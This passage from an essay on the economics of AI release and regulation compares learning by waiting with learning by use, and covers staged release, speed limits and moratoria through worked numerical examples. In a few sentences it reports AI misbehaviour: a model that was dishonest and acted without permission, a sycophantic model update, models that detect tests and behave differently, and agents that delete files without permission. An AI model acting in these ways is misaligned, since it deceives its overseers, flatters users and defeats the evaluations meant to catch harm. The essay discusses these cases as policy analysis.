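- If it is harmful and the planner has noticed, the share x is stuck with it, which costs 0.2 × x × 30x = 6x².

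Together these come to 2 + 8x − 6x². Releasing two-thirds is best, with a value of about 4.67, compared with 4 for full release and 2 for waiting.

The prospect of learning by use makes this planner more cautious. Instead of releasing the model to everyone, they hold back a third of the potential users so that those people can avoid it if harm appears. But the information adds only 0.67 to the planner's expected value, compared with 4 when waiting reveals the truth, because most users have to be exposed before the planner has a good chance of finding out.

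| Chance that the model is harmful | Value of full release now | Best share to release if only use is informative | Value of releasing that share | Value of waiting if waiting reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 100% | 12 | 9 |
| 15% | 8 | 94% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 67% | 4.7 | 8 |
| 25% | 0 | 50% | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 30% | −4 | 0% | 0 | 7 |

If the chance of harm is below 1/7, immediate full release is best whether the knowledge comes from waiting or from use. If it is above 25 per cent, a planner who expected to learn nothing would never release the AI model, but one who can learn by use should release part of it as long as the chance of harm is below about 29 per cent. Gans observes that learning by use makes optimists more careful and pessimists bolder. In this analysis, learning by waiting can only delay release or leave the first step unchanged.

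If the planner can withdraw a harmful model completely, the last of the four costs disappears and the value is 2 + 8x, so full release is best and worth 10. Release can be worthwhile even with an expected loss in the first period, because the planner learns what to do in the second. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the planner loses 2 on average in the first period but gains 7 on average in the second, because it continues only with a benign model. With no discounting, release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 2b/(2b + d), or 40 per cent. A developer that could learn just as much by waiting should release immediately only if the chance is below 25 per cent, because it doesn't have to risk a loss to get the information.

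The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper has different formulas from those used here. It has a minus sign in the denominator of the last limit, which would raise the limit to 67 per cent, although the draft's own proof leads to 40 per cent. Its formula for the best irreversible share would give 83 per cent, but that share is worth only 4.5 according to the expression the formula is meant to maximise.

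Gans also considers spending to limit damage, for example on cybersecurity or support for displaced workers. If such spending cut d from 40 to 30, immediate full release would be worth 8 even if adoption were irreversible. Waiting to learn the truth would also be worth 8, and no partial release would be worth more. A society therefore gains less from discovering a harm early when it can do more to limit it.

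### How much use it takes to learn

Gans assumes that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to adoption. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right policy depends on how much people learn from each further bit of development, and the release example supports them. If a trial with 1 per cent of users always revealed the truth, it would be worth 7.96, almost as much as learning by waiting. If a trial with 10 per cent of users exposed 90 per cent of harmful models, it would be worth about 7.1.

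Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion for land. When the chance of learning rises with the amount of land developed, the best plan is often to develop only part of it. In Arrow and Fisher's model, by contrast, the planner always develops everything or nothing. The prospect of learning by use can even lead a planner to preserve more land than they otherwise would.

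The size of trial needed to detect a harm from AI depends on how common the harm is. A fault that seriously harms one user in 100,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a trial with 1,000 users. With 500,000 users, the chance is above 99 per cent. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms early enough to limit the damage. This is good advice for common faults that appear quickly, but a small trial is much less useful for a rare fault, or for a harm that arises only when almost everyone uses the same system.

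Small trials can also make a harmless technology look harmful. In Gans's example, AI may make it harder for schools to assess students, which could demotivate the students. Over a longer period, it may also give them new and more personal ways to learn. A regulator who watched a few schools for one term might see only the harm.

A developer that hosts its own model can limit access to a tenth of its customers, but published weights are available to everyone, so for open weights x is in practice either 0 or 1. If only use is informative, full release is then better than waiting, by 4 to 2, but learning contributes nothing to this result. The developer would discover the harm too late to act on it, although the knowledge might still help people defend themselves or improve decisions about later models.

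### What laboratories find and what use reveals

AI companies have found some serious problems without releasing the models involved. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was sometimes dishonest and went ahead with tasks without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. These findings concern what a single model can do or how it behaves when given a task, which researchers can test before release. For such dangers, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is fairly realistic, provided someone is doing the research.

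Testing can miss problems, as it did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI explained that its offline evaluations of the update had generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the update also seemed to like it. OpenAI had therefore already learned from use on a small scale, but it drew the wrong conclusion because a test of whether people liked the model was bound to make flattery look like a success.

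According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company planned to let more users try models and give feedback before deployment. Adding testers should help, but it addresses only part of the problem, since a larger group asked the same question might have given the same answer. Once developers know about a fault like flattery, they can test the next model for it before release. Learning by use can therefore make later learning by waiting much more productive.

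Tests also often fail to anticipate how models perform in the real world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by OECD.AI. One reason is that test conditions can differ greatly from real ones. A press release for the same report, carried by AAP, adds that some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. In the release example, waiting is worthwhile only if tests would catch more than a third of harmful models. If harmful models behave well whenever they detect a test, the share caught could be far lower than the developer believes.

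Some harms are very hard to study in a laboratory. Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's paper, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. Each depends on how millions of people and firms adapt over several years. Gans's argument is strongest for these harms, because a pause would mostly postpone the evidence. But by the time the evidence arrives, withdrawing the technology may be too costly.

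As an example of irreversibility, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools use language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even after it becomes clear that they harm students' learning. But the harm would probably become clear only because schools had used the models. The example therefore fits their assumption about irreversibility better than their assumption that learning about a technology doesn't depend on adopting it.

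One decision-maker can also wait while another uses the technology. A country that keeps AI out of its schools for five years can learn by waiting, because it can study the results in countries that allowed it. That knowledge still comes from use, and if every country waited, none would learn much about how AI affects schools.

Whether an experiment counts as waiting or use also depends on the decision. If a company is deciding whether to release a finished model, testing that model is learning by waiting. If the company is deciding whether to build the model, the same tests are learning by use, because they require the model to exist. This is why Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger systems. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which models both kinds of learning together, likewise judges the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight,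 because continued scaling taught people a great deal.

That does not mean building first is always better. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that delaying safety research until models are stronger is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date. Both conditions are plausible for some research, such as tests designed around one model's weaknesses, but less plausible for basic work on monitoring AI systems if the methods carry over from one model to the next.

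### Harms that leave no one to learn

Learning by use is valuable only if someone can act on what they learn. Suppose that a harmful model, instead of doing 30 in damage in each of two periods, does all 60 in the first by killing everyone. This figure is far too small for such an event, but it keeps the comparison simple. Releasing the model now is still worth 16 − 12 = 4. The ability to withdraw the model would raise this to 10 if the damage were spread over both periods, but it adds nothing here because nobody would be left to withdraw it. Waiting for a conclusive laboratory result is still worth 8.

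A period of safe use would be reassuring even in this case. But the developer would stop only if it discovered that the model was deadly, and nobody would survive to make that discovery. Planning to stop in that event is therefore no better than committing in advance to use in both periods. With a more realistic loss, the release would look much worse, and learning by use would still add no value.

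Gans's argument is mainly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which resemble the harms of earlier information technologies. It should therefore not be used to support faster adoption of systems that might cause extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also fits extinction poorly, because it assumes that society survives the disaster and that some sectors can then go back to the old technology.

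A safe record is also weak evidence about more capable systems. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every year without a disaster makes the planner more confident in the technology, even though its capabilities keep growing. Suppose that in year 40 a new generation of AI were different enough to return the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. In the slower-growth case, the planner should then use the technology in about 1 per cent of sectors instead of 78 per cent.

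Knowledge about fatal dangers therefore has to come from laboratory work or from smaller failures with the same cause. For example, when an AI agent deletes files without permission, the damage is limited and researchers can study why it happened. Studying smaller failures helps only if a system that could kill everyone would first fail in smaller ways, and a system that could recognise tests and behave well in them might not fail in those ways first.

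## Tests, staged release and speed limits

Regulators can learn about an AI system both by waiting for research and by letting some people use it in the meantime. Either may reveal evidence of harm, and they have to decide how much use to allow before the slower evidence comes in.

### What a test adds to waiting

Attanasi and Montesano split the total gain from learning into a waiting value and a testing value. The waiting value is how much more the best plan is worth when information may arrive by itself than when none will arrive. The testing value is how much more the best plan is worth when the planner can also learn by developing some of the land.

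In the release example, if waiting always reveals the truth, the waiting value is 4, the same as the value of information.

As in Gans's model of irreversible adoption, the price of a test is that everyone in the trial is stuck with the model if it proves harmful. Suppose that waiting reveals the truth with probability q, and that releasing the model to a share x of users adds x/2 to that probability. If the planner later releases it to everyone else unless harm appears, the expected value is

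2 + 2x + 6(1 − x)(q + x/2)

Without any learning, the plan is worth 2 + 2x. The rest of its value comes from the harm that learning could prevent among people not yet using the model.

| Chance that waiting reveals the truth | Best plan without a trial | Best share for a trial | Waiting value | Testing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release to everyone (4) | 83% (4.08) | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1/3 | Release or wait (4) | 50% (4.75) | 0 | 0.75 |
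| 1/2 | Wait (5) | 33% (5.33) | 1 | 0.33 |

In the top row, the trial protects a sixth of users from a release that would otherwise have reached them all. In the bottom row, it exposes a third of users who would otherwise have been spared for a period.

A trial is most useful to a planner who is undecided between releasing and waiting. Attanasi and Montesano write that the testing value always rises with the chance of free information, but their formulas show this only when the planner would otherwise release at once. When the planner would otherwise wait, a higher chance of free information lowers the testing value.

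### Trial first, then permit or withdraw

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study trials that a developer can end. In their model, a developer can sell an AI system to some or all of N households in the first period and withdraw it before the second. A trial with m users is informative with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something. Because α is less than 1, the first few users add more to this probability than later ones.

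The best policy has two stages. If the expected benefits cover the expected harm to everyone, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it requires a trial with at most

m = κ · min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}

users. Here Λ is the expected gain per person from acting on an informative trial, divided by the expected loss from each person who takes part. After the trial, the regulator permits full release if the expected benefits now exceed the expected harm, and orders a withdrawal if they do not.

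Suppose that the chance of harm in the release example is 50 per cent, that withdrawal is perfect, and that α is 1/2. Each trial user adds an expected loss of 10. A conclusive result is worth 5 per person, because the regulator would then release the model only if it was benign. If only full use is certain to give a conclusive result, the best trial includes about 6 per cent of users, has a one-in-four chance of producing one, and is worth about 0.6. If 10 per cent of users are enough to be certain, a trial of that size is worth 4. The regulator would therefore gain a great deal by learning more from each trial user, for example by carefully recording what happens to them.

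Guerreiro and colleagues also represent irreversible releases, by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator either approves or forbids the system. This brings back the now-or-never comparison, since it leaves out both a later release and the protection of people outside the trial. Their treatment of permanent release is therefore a poor guide for open weights, although their two-stage rule is a good one for hosted models.

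### When developers and regulators disagree

Economists usually recommend that whoever harms other people pay a tax equal to the harm, known as a Pigouvian tax. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such taxes do not work as intended when developers are more optimistic than regulators.

In the example, suppose the developer earns the benefit of 10 per period as revenue, and a harmful model does 40 in damage to others. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 50 per cent and the developer puts it at 10 per cent. If the developer has to pay for damage after it happens, it expects to pay 4 and earn 10, so it releases the model to everyone immediately. A developer that shared the regulator's estimate would expect to pay 20 and would choose the 6 per cent trial voluntarily.

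The regulator could instead charge in advance for its own estimate of the damage, 20 per user. Each trial user would then cost the developer 10, as the regulator intends. But the developer thinks a trial will very probably clear the model, so it values a conclusive result at 9 per person instead of 5 and runs the trial on 20 per cent of users. Correcting this would require an extra charge that depends on the developer's beliefs, and developers could reduce that charge by pretending to be more worried than they are. A single tax rate for all developers would make some trials too large and others too small.

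A limit of 6 per cent avoids the problem because the regulator can set it using only its own estimate. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will use the whole allowance.

This result depends on using the regulator's beliefs to judge what is good for society. If the developer was right about the 10 per cent, full release would have brought an expected 6 in the first period, and the limit gives up nearly all of it. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks and disagreement is small. They see the United States as closer to a liability approach. The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision before full deployment.

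Even without disagreement, liability would be limited because companies cannot pay for very large damage. If the developer could never owe more than its revenue, it would lose at most the 10 it had earned, so it would have no financial reason to hold back.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Regulators may not know what a firm will learn as it develops a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy that does best under the least favourable learning process, in a model where the firm learns only by developing further. That policy charges a fixed entry fee, adds no further charge up to a quota, and bans development beyond the quota. Because the tax does not rise with development below the quota, the firm's decision to stop before reaching it depends on what it has learned and not on the tax.

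The absolute stop guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a firm gains 10 from a benign model but bears only 15 of the 30 lost from a harmful one. For a single period of use, it would go ahead if the chance of harm was below 40 per cent, while society would want it below 25 per cent. When the feared harm is a rare disaster, each stage without one makes the firm only a little more confident. Its estimate of the risk can stay low enough for the firm to continue, but too high for society, at every stage. With no regulation, or with an ordinary tax on each unit of development, society's possible losses in their model can grow without limit.

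*Technology Speed Limits*, by the same two economists, adds learning by waiting. A firm chooses the scale of a technology in each period, and information arrives both as the scale grows and as time passes. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps the scale at each date based on what it has learned so far. It sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the cap would be a third of users in the first period and would rise to all users in the second, unless harm had appeared.

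The paper proves two theorems about this policy:

- No other system of taxes, subsidies or limits guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm learns privately and however much less it cares about harm than society does.
- If the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

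The second theorem matters because a firm that expects a policy to change can influence the change through its behavior. For example, a regulator might announce heavy charges but want to drop them once the firm has expanded. The speed limit is what the regulator would choose at every date, so the regulator doesn't have to commit to it in advance.

The proof of the first theorem starts with a firm that knows exactly what the regulator knows. The regulator then cannot do better than choosing the firm's scale directly, so no policy can guarantee a better result. Under the speed limit, a firm that always expands to the cap produces the same result as that direct choice.

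A firm that expands more slowly than the cap allows will sometimes hold back a harmless technology, but on average society does at least as well as if the firm had expanded to the cap. The firm is giving up profit that the rules allow, so it must either have bad news that the regulator lacks or want to stay small in case bad news arrives. Because the firm cares less about harm, relative to gains, than society does, a reason strong enough to hold back the firm is more than strong enough for society. In the two-period release example, society prefers to wait for the truth when the chance of harm is above 1/7, while a firm that bears half of the loss prefers to wait only when it is above 1/4. Any estimate that makes the firm wait would therefore make society wait too.

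These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back, so the limit may be needlessly strict for a hosted model. They also assume that more of the technology is either always better or always worse, and that the regulator knows no more than the firm. A government with secret intelligence might know that a technology was safe when the firm did not, and the firm's caution could then be a loss to society. Its caution could also be a loss if the firm fears lawsuits more than society fears the harm.

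The model can also cover cases where a bad technology becomes good as safety research or new laws take effect. Delay then has simple option value as well, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy. *Technology Speed Limits* leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Regulators would also have to decide what to measure, since an AI system's number of users, computing power and abilities do not rise together.

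### When a pilot is worth its cost

A business considering AI for its own work can also test before committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, whose author works at an AI investment firm, compares deploying a system fully, waiting, and running a pilot. Full deployment has a cost the business cannot recover, and the installed system captures only part of later improvements in AI. Waiting is free and lets the business see how good the models become. A pilot brings in no revenue but builds skills that make later deployment more profitable.

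The pilot is better than waiting if those skills raise the expected value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs. It is also better than deploying now if its value, minus that cost, is higher than the value of deploying now.

In one numerical case, deployment costs 2, and a pilot costs 0.12 and raises the business's capability by half. AI models are expected to improve by 80 per cent on average, but a system installed now would capture only a fifth of that improvement. The pilot is then worth 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying now. The pilot would still be better than waiting at any cost up to about 0.22. If the installed system could capture four-fifths of the improvement, deploying now would be worth 0.358 and the business should skip the pilot.

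The figures are illustrative. Unlike in a safety trial, the business in the model knows in advance how much the pilot will teach it, and nobody outside the business can be harmed. The model's central condition still applies to safety trials, so a trial that leaves nothing useful for the later decision is worth less than waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends deciding beforehand which observable result would lead to deployment and which would end the project.

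### Staged release in practice

AI companies already release many models in stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which examines what developers disclose, found that seven described the stages of a model's release. Google says it may begin with internal tests, then give access to trusted outside testers and later to a small portion of its users. It may also add countries and languages gradually while it checks that its safeguards work.

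This resembles the two-stage rule, except that the company chooses the size of the trial and the standard for passing it. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, an unregulated developer that bears some of the harm also runs trials when the risk is high enough. But it exposes more people than the regulator would, and then sells some systems that the regulator would withdraw. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, should administer the levels of access.

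A limited release can have purposes other than learning. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as a trial of the kind their theory predicts, designed to produce information about risks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports instead that Anthropic restricted the model because it thought the model was so good at finding software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

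Having time to repair known flaws is a simple option value. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic announced no plan for a commercial release, although the company released later models that June. Project Glasswing therefore looks more like a head start for defenders than the first stage of a two-stage test, though it could have been both.

Releasing a model in stages is especially useful when the last step is the hardest to undo. A software developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then offering hosted access, and releasing the weights last. In the release example, suppose that one period of hosting brings half the benefits and harms of open release and exposes a share d of harmful models. The model's developer then publishes the weights unless it has found harm. This plan is worth 3 + 6d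 and publishing at once is worth 4, so hosting first is better if it would expose more than one in six harmful models.

That requirement is easy to meet for faults that appear in ordinary use, but it may be hard to meet for misuse by people who first remove a model's safeguards, because they cannot do this while the developer hosts the model. A trial with selected partners has a similar gap, since security companies can show what a model does for defenders but not how criminals would use it.

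### Harms that appear only at scale

A small trial is a reliable guide to full release only if full release causes the same kinds of harm on a larger scale. Guerreiro and colleagues assume this in their model, where the harm to each person rises in proportion to the number of users, and the harm seen in the first period equals the long-run harm apart from random error. Some harms of AI probably do not follow this pattern. If one bank uses a faulty model to manage its investments, it may lose money, but if every bank uses the same model, they may all sell at once and cause a crash.

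Suppose that the model in the release example is harmless as long as no more than half of its potential users have it. If everyone uses it, there is a 20 per cent chance that it yields −30 per period instead of 10. Nobody can find out which it will yield without releasing it to more than half of its potential users.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone now, with no way back | 4 |
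| Release to half now and to everyone later | 7 |
| Release to half and stop there | 10 |
| Release to everyone now, and cut back to half if harm appears | 11 |

A trial with half of the users would go perfectly but reveal nothing about the danger. A regulator who expanded because of the clean result would get 7 instead of 10. Staged release can make this mistake more likely, because each successful stage looks like evidence about the next.

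*Technology Speed Limits* handles part of this problem. It allows for side effects that become visible only after a technology has been used at large scale for long enough, which is a reason to pause between increases as well as to keep them small. But it assumes a bad technology does some harm at every scale, so it leaves out thresholds like the one in this example.

Smaller steps reduce the damage from crossing a threshold, but they do not reveal where it is. In the example, crossing it is worthwhile only if people can cut back afterwards, and even then the advantage over stopping at half is small, at 11 to 10. The advantage grows if the model will be in use for many periods, because the benefits of a benign model then last longer. Before each large expansion, a regulator should therefore check that it could still reverse the step, even if every earlier stage has gone well.

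## When restraint and regulation are themselves hard to undo

A regulator that holds back an AI system until more evidence arrives usually assumes that it can relax the restriction later. The release example rests on the same assumption, because a developer that waits can still release its model in the second period. If restraint is also hard to reverse, waiting is worth less, and in some cases the prospect of learning becomes a reason to release at once.

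### Which step leaves more open

Economists speak of an irreversibility effect when people who expect to learn more choose a more flexible first step, which need not be restraint. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines the effect as holding if a planner who expects better information chooses a first step at least as close to the most flexible option as a planner who expects worse information would.

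Suppose the truth about the model in the release example becomes known after one period, whatever the developer does. The table gives the value of releasing now minus the value of holding back.

| What the developer can undo after one period | If nobody learns anything | If everyone learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back, but not release | 2 | −4 |
| Release, but not holding back | 4 | 10 |
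| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

The top row is the original example, where the prospect of learning turns release from the better choice into the worse one. In the second row, the developer can fully withdraw a harmful model but cannot reverse a decision to hold back, as under a permanent ban. Learning then makes release look better by 6, the same amount by which it makes release look worse in the top row. If the developer can undo both steps or neither, learning does not affect the first choice.

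In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a general condition that separates these cases. Let J(x, p) be the most a planner can expect from later periods after a first step of size x, where p stands for the planner's beliefs by then. The condition concerns the extra J that comes from a larger x:

- If this extra amount is a concave function of p, better information calls for a smaller x.
- If it is a convex function of p, better information calls for a larger x.

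A concave function bends downwards, so its average falls when beliefs spread out. In the top row of the table, releasing the model instead of waiting adds min(0, 10 − 40p) in the second period, which is concave in p, the chance of harm. This is 0 if p stays at 0.2. If the developer learns the truth, p becomes either 0 or 1, and the average falls to 0.2 × (−30) = −6. In the second row, releasing adds max(0, 10 − 40p), which is convex, so learning raises its average from 2 to 8.

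The condition gives no answer when the function is convex for some beliefs and concave for others. Ulph and Ulph showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither version of the condition, so they derived a different one for it.

It can also be hard to tell which choice keeps more options open. Narain and colleagues describe a firm that must fix the size of its plant before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. A small plant lets the firm produce the widest range of output if workers can easily replace machines, but otherwise the firm needs a large one. Keeping options open therefore sometimes means spending money early. A testing laboratory could be such an investment for a government that may one day have to judge dangerous AI systems.

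### Spending on control is also sunk

Climate policy involves two irreversible steps. Greenhouse gases remain in the atmosphere for a long time, and power companies can't recover the money they spend on equipment to control them, even if the danger turns out to be small. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the tension between the two. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in control, in case the investment is wasted.

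Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives an example in which the second concern outweighs the first. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 per cent of the accumulated stock disappears each year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. The expected figure stays the same in later years, but the actual figure may rise or fall, with a volatility of 20 per cent. The government can permanently end the emissions at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion.

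At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a ton does 20/(0.04 + 0.02), or about $333, of damage over its lifetime. Ending the emissions permanently prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so the NPV is $0.5 billion, and under the ordinary rule the government would act at any damage above $16 a ton. But the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, more than the NPV, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton. Under the same rule, a firm with the same volatility and discount rate would wait until a project was worth twice its cost.

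The doubling comes from the sunk cost. Suppose the government could instead pay for control one year at a time, at $80 million, and stop whenever it liked. Doing this forever would cost the same $2 billion in total, but the government should start as soon as the damage passed $16, however uncertain the future was.

Even if none of the pollutant ever disappeared, the correct threshold would be about double the ordinary one, at about $21 instead of $11, so at $20 the government should still wait. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to a future course of cuts, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He also concedes that assuming all of the policy's costs are sunk may be extreme.

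Sims and Finnoff's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (2016) reports that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. The balance can change if a little more pollution might trigger an abrupt and permanent shift. Lemoine's *Optimal Policy in a Tipping Climate* finds that such tipping points raise the optimal carbon tax and that the resulting policies lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

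Pindyck's reasoning applies fairly well to AI when companies are gradually expanding hosted services, because another year of inaction resembles another year of emissions. It applies less well when a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model. A year's delay then allows the whole irreversible step, which is much more like a tipping point.

### If a restriction may never lift

Suppose a developer holds its model back for one period and learns the truth, but has a probability w of losing the chance to release it, for example because a ban is still in force. Waiting is worth 8(1 − w) and releasing now is worth 4, so waiting is better if w is below 1/2.

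As with the chance of learning, the limit depends heavily on how dangerous the model is.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Waiting is better if w is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | no w is low enough |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% | 32% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 22% | 69% |
| 24% | 89% |

If the chance of harm is above 25 per cent, releasing now has a negative expected value, so the developer should hold back even if it could never release the model later. But someone who puts the chance of harm at 15 per cent should support a restriction intended to be temporary only if it is almost certain to be lifted.

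Losing the chance to release matters only if the model is benign, because nobody should release a harmful one. So w is the chance that a restriction stays in place after people learn the model is benign. That may be lower than the overall chance that it stays in place, since learning this gives people a reason to lift it.

A restriction can also end late. If the model's effects last five periods instead of two, releasing now is worth 10, and waiting one period to learn whether the model is benign is worth 32. Each extra period that a benign model stays blocked lowers the expected value of waiting by 8. Two extra periods would lower it to 16, which is still better than immediate release, but a third would lower it to 8, which is worse.

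The legal form of a restriction probably has a large effect on w. The US government lifted its June 2026 controls on Fable 5 in less than three weeks, without needing a new law. A statute is harder to remove. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance from the Institute for Law & AI, that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They also think regulatory systems are "stickier" than people expect, which can make changing course difficult and costly.

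An expiry date reduces this problem because lawmakers then have to act to keep a moratorium rather than to end it. But a moratorium may expire before the evidence is ready, and in the two-period example, waiting is worth only 2 if it ends without news. Lawmakers should therefore base any expiry date on how long particular studies will take.

### What a long pause could dismantle

Even when the law permits a restart, the developer may have lost some of what it needs to do so. Let R be the cost of restarting, which the developer pays only if the model proves benign. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (10 − R), which is better than releasing now if R is below 5, half of what a benign model yields in a period. If R is above 10, the developer won't restart even if the model proves benign, so the pause becomes permanent although no one decided that it should.

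Any estimate of R for a national or worldwide pause would be guesswork, but some kinds of capacity seem easier to recover than others. Chips are probably among the easiest. Under a ban on training new models, companies could still run existing ones on the same chips. A chip in storage still works, although it loses value as faster ones appear. Companies can also store code and trained weights cheaply.

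Skilled teams are harder to recover. Their members take other jobs, and few will have written down everything they know about managing a huge training run. A laboratory that lost its staff, investors and customers might have to start again almost from nothing. A pause of a few months need not cause such losses, since a company can keep paying people while they work on something else. But a pause with no stated end gives staff and investors a reason to leave early, so R could rise soon after it begins.

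Losing safety researchers would do a different kind of damage, because waiting is worthwhile only if someone is learning. If a pause reduced companies' income and they cut safety research in response, it could stop the learning that justifies it. In the release example, waiting is worth 2 + 6q, where q is the chance of learning the truth in time. If the pause reduced q from 60 per cent to 25 per cent, the value of waiting would fall from 5.6 to 3.5, and immediate release would be better. Anyone designing a moratorium should therefore decide who will pay for the research and which models researchers may still use.

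Closing a public evaluation body is also an irreversible step, although officials may see it as an ordinary saving. Suppose such a body costs 1 per period to keep and would take a full period to rebuild. If a model like the one in the example appears next period, the body's tests raise the value of the best decision from 4 to 8. The government should keep the body if the chance of such a model appearing is above one in four, even though the body will often have nothing urgent to do. If the government could rebuild the body overnight, it could safely close it until such a model appeared.

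Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, which suggests that rebuilding would be slow. Under President Biden, the US government proposed a rule that would have made companies building the most advanced systems report their safety tests and security measures. The burden would have been small, with about five companies each sending an email every few months, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A measure that officials can introduce without a statute is easy to remove, whether it proves mistaken or useful.

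### Should legislatures wait?

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, applies real options to legislation. Rinehart argues that regulators have an option because they can act now or wait until they know more. Passing a law today gives up some of that flexibility and risks getting the rules wrong. This is his reply to the common complaint that law is falling behind AI and should catch up.

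This argument depends on a premise the essay doesn't defend, that legislators can't easily repeal a bad law. If repeal were easy, they would lose little by trying a law. Winter and Bullock's remarks on sticky regulation support the premise, as does Sims's earlier abstract of the work on opposing irreversibilities, which lists "political inflexibility" beside sunk costs. A law can also become useless before anyone repeals it. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was written to anticipate problems with home taping but became mostly obsolete almost immediately because of personal computers.

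However, a developer that waits keeps its model unreleased, while a legislature that waits lets developers release theirs. An argument for legislative patience may therefore be an argument for allowing the irreversible step, and the claim that "waiting has option value" is ambiguous unless it is clear who is waiting.

Both kinds of irreversibility fit into one comparison. Suppose that a legislature can restrict the model for a period while researchers find out whether it is harmful, but that with probability w it fails to lift the restriction from a benign model. If it doesn't act, developers release the model now, and the government can withdraw a harmful one after a period with probability ρ. Restricting first is better if

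8(1 − w) > 4 + 6ρ

| Chance that the government can later withdraw a harmful model (ρ) | Restricting first is better if w is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 67% or more | no w is low enough |

Rinehart can reasonably claim that ρ is well above zero for many uses of AI. He counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, and mentions powers over consumer protection and product recalls. A regulator can probably stop a lender from using a biased model on its own computers, but the same powers would do much less about published weights. Rinehart also argues that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which is hard to accept for any harm that leaves nobody to respond.

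Waiting can also let a harmful practice become fixed. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, analyse a case in which failing to act is the irreversible choice. If nutrients from sewage pollute a lake for long enough, its trout decline and a less desirable fish may take their place. Cleaning the water later may not bring the trout back, because the other fish is established. A government that waits may therefore learn of the danger too late, whereas it can lift pollution controls if it learns that the lake was never in danger.

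AI could displace older practices in a similar way. If employers stop training junior staff because AI does their work, a later law might restrict the AI but would not immediately supply experienced staff. Companies that profit from a practice will also defend it, so a law that could have passed early on may be politically impossible a few years later.

In Fisher and Hanemann's general formula, the correction to an ordinary estimate of the benefits of control is the value of what the government will learn if it acts now minus the value of what it will learn if it doesn't. The correction favours control if the first value is larger and inaction if the second is larger.

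A law that blocks regulation can be as hard to reverse as regulation itself. In June 2025 the US Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed it partly because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to pass substantial AI legislation soon afterwards. They would prefer Congress to wait until it knows which state laws are burdensome and then override those. Rinehart, by contrast, worries about hasty, badly designed state laws. Real-options reasoning lends some support to both positions, and the disagreement is largely about which mistake Congress would find easier to correct.

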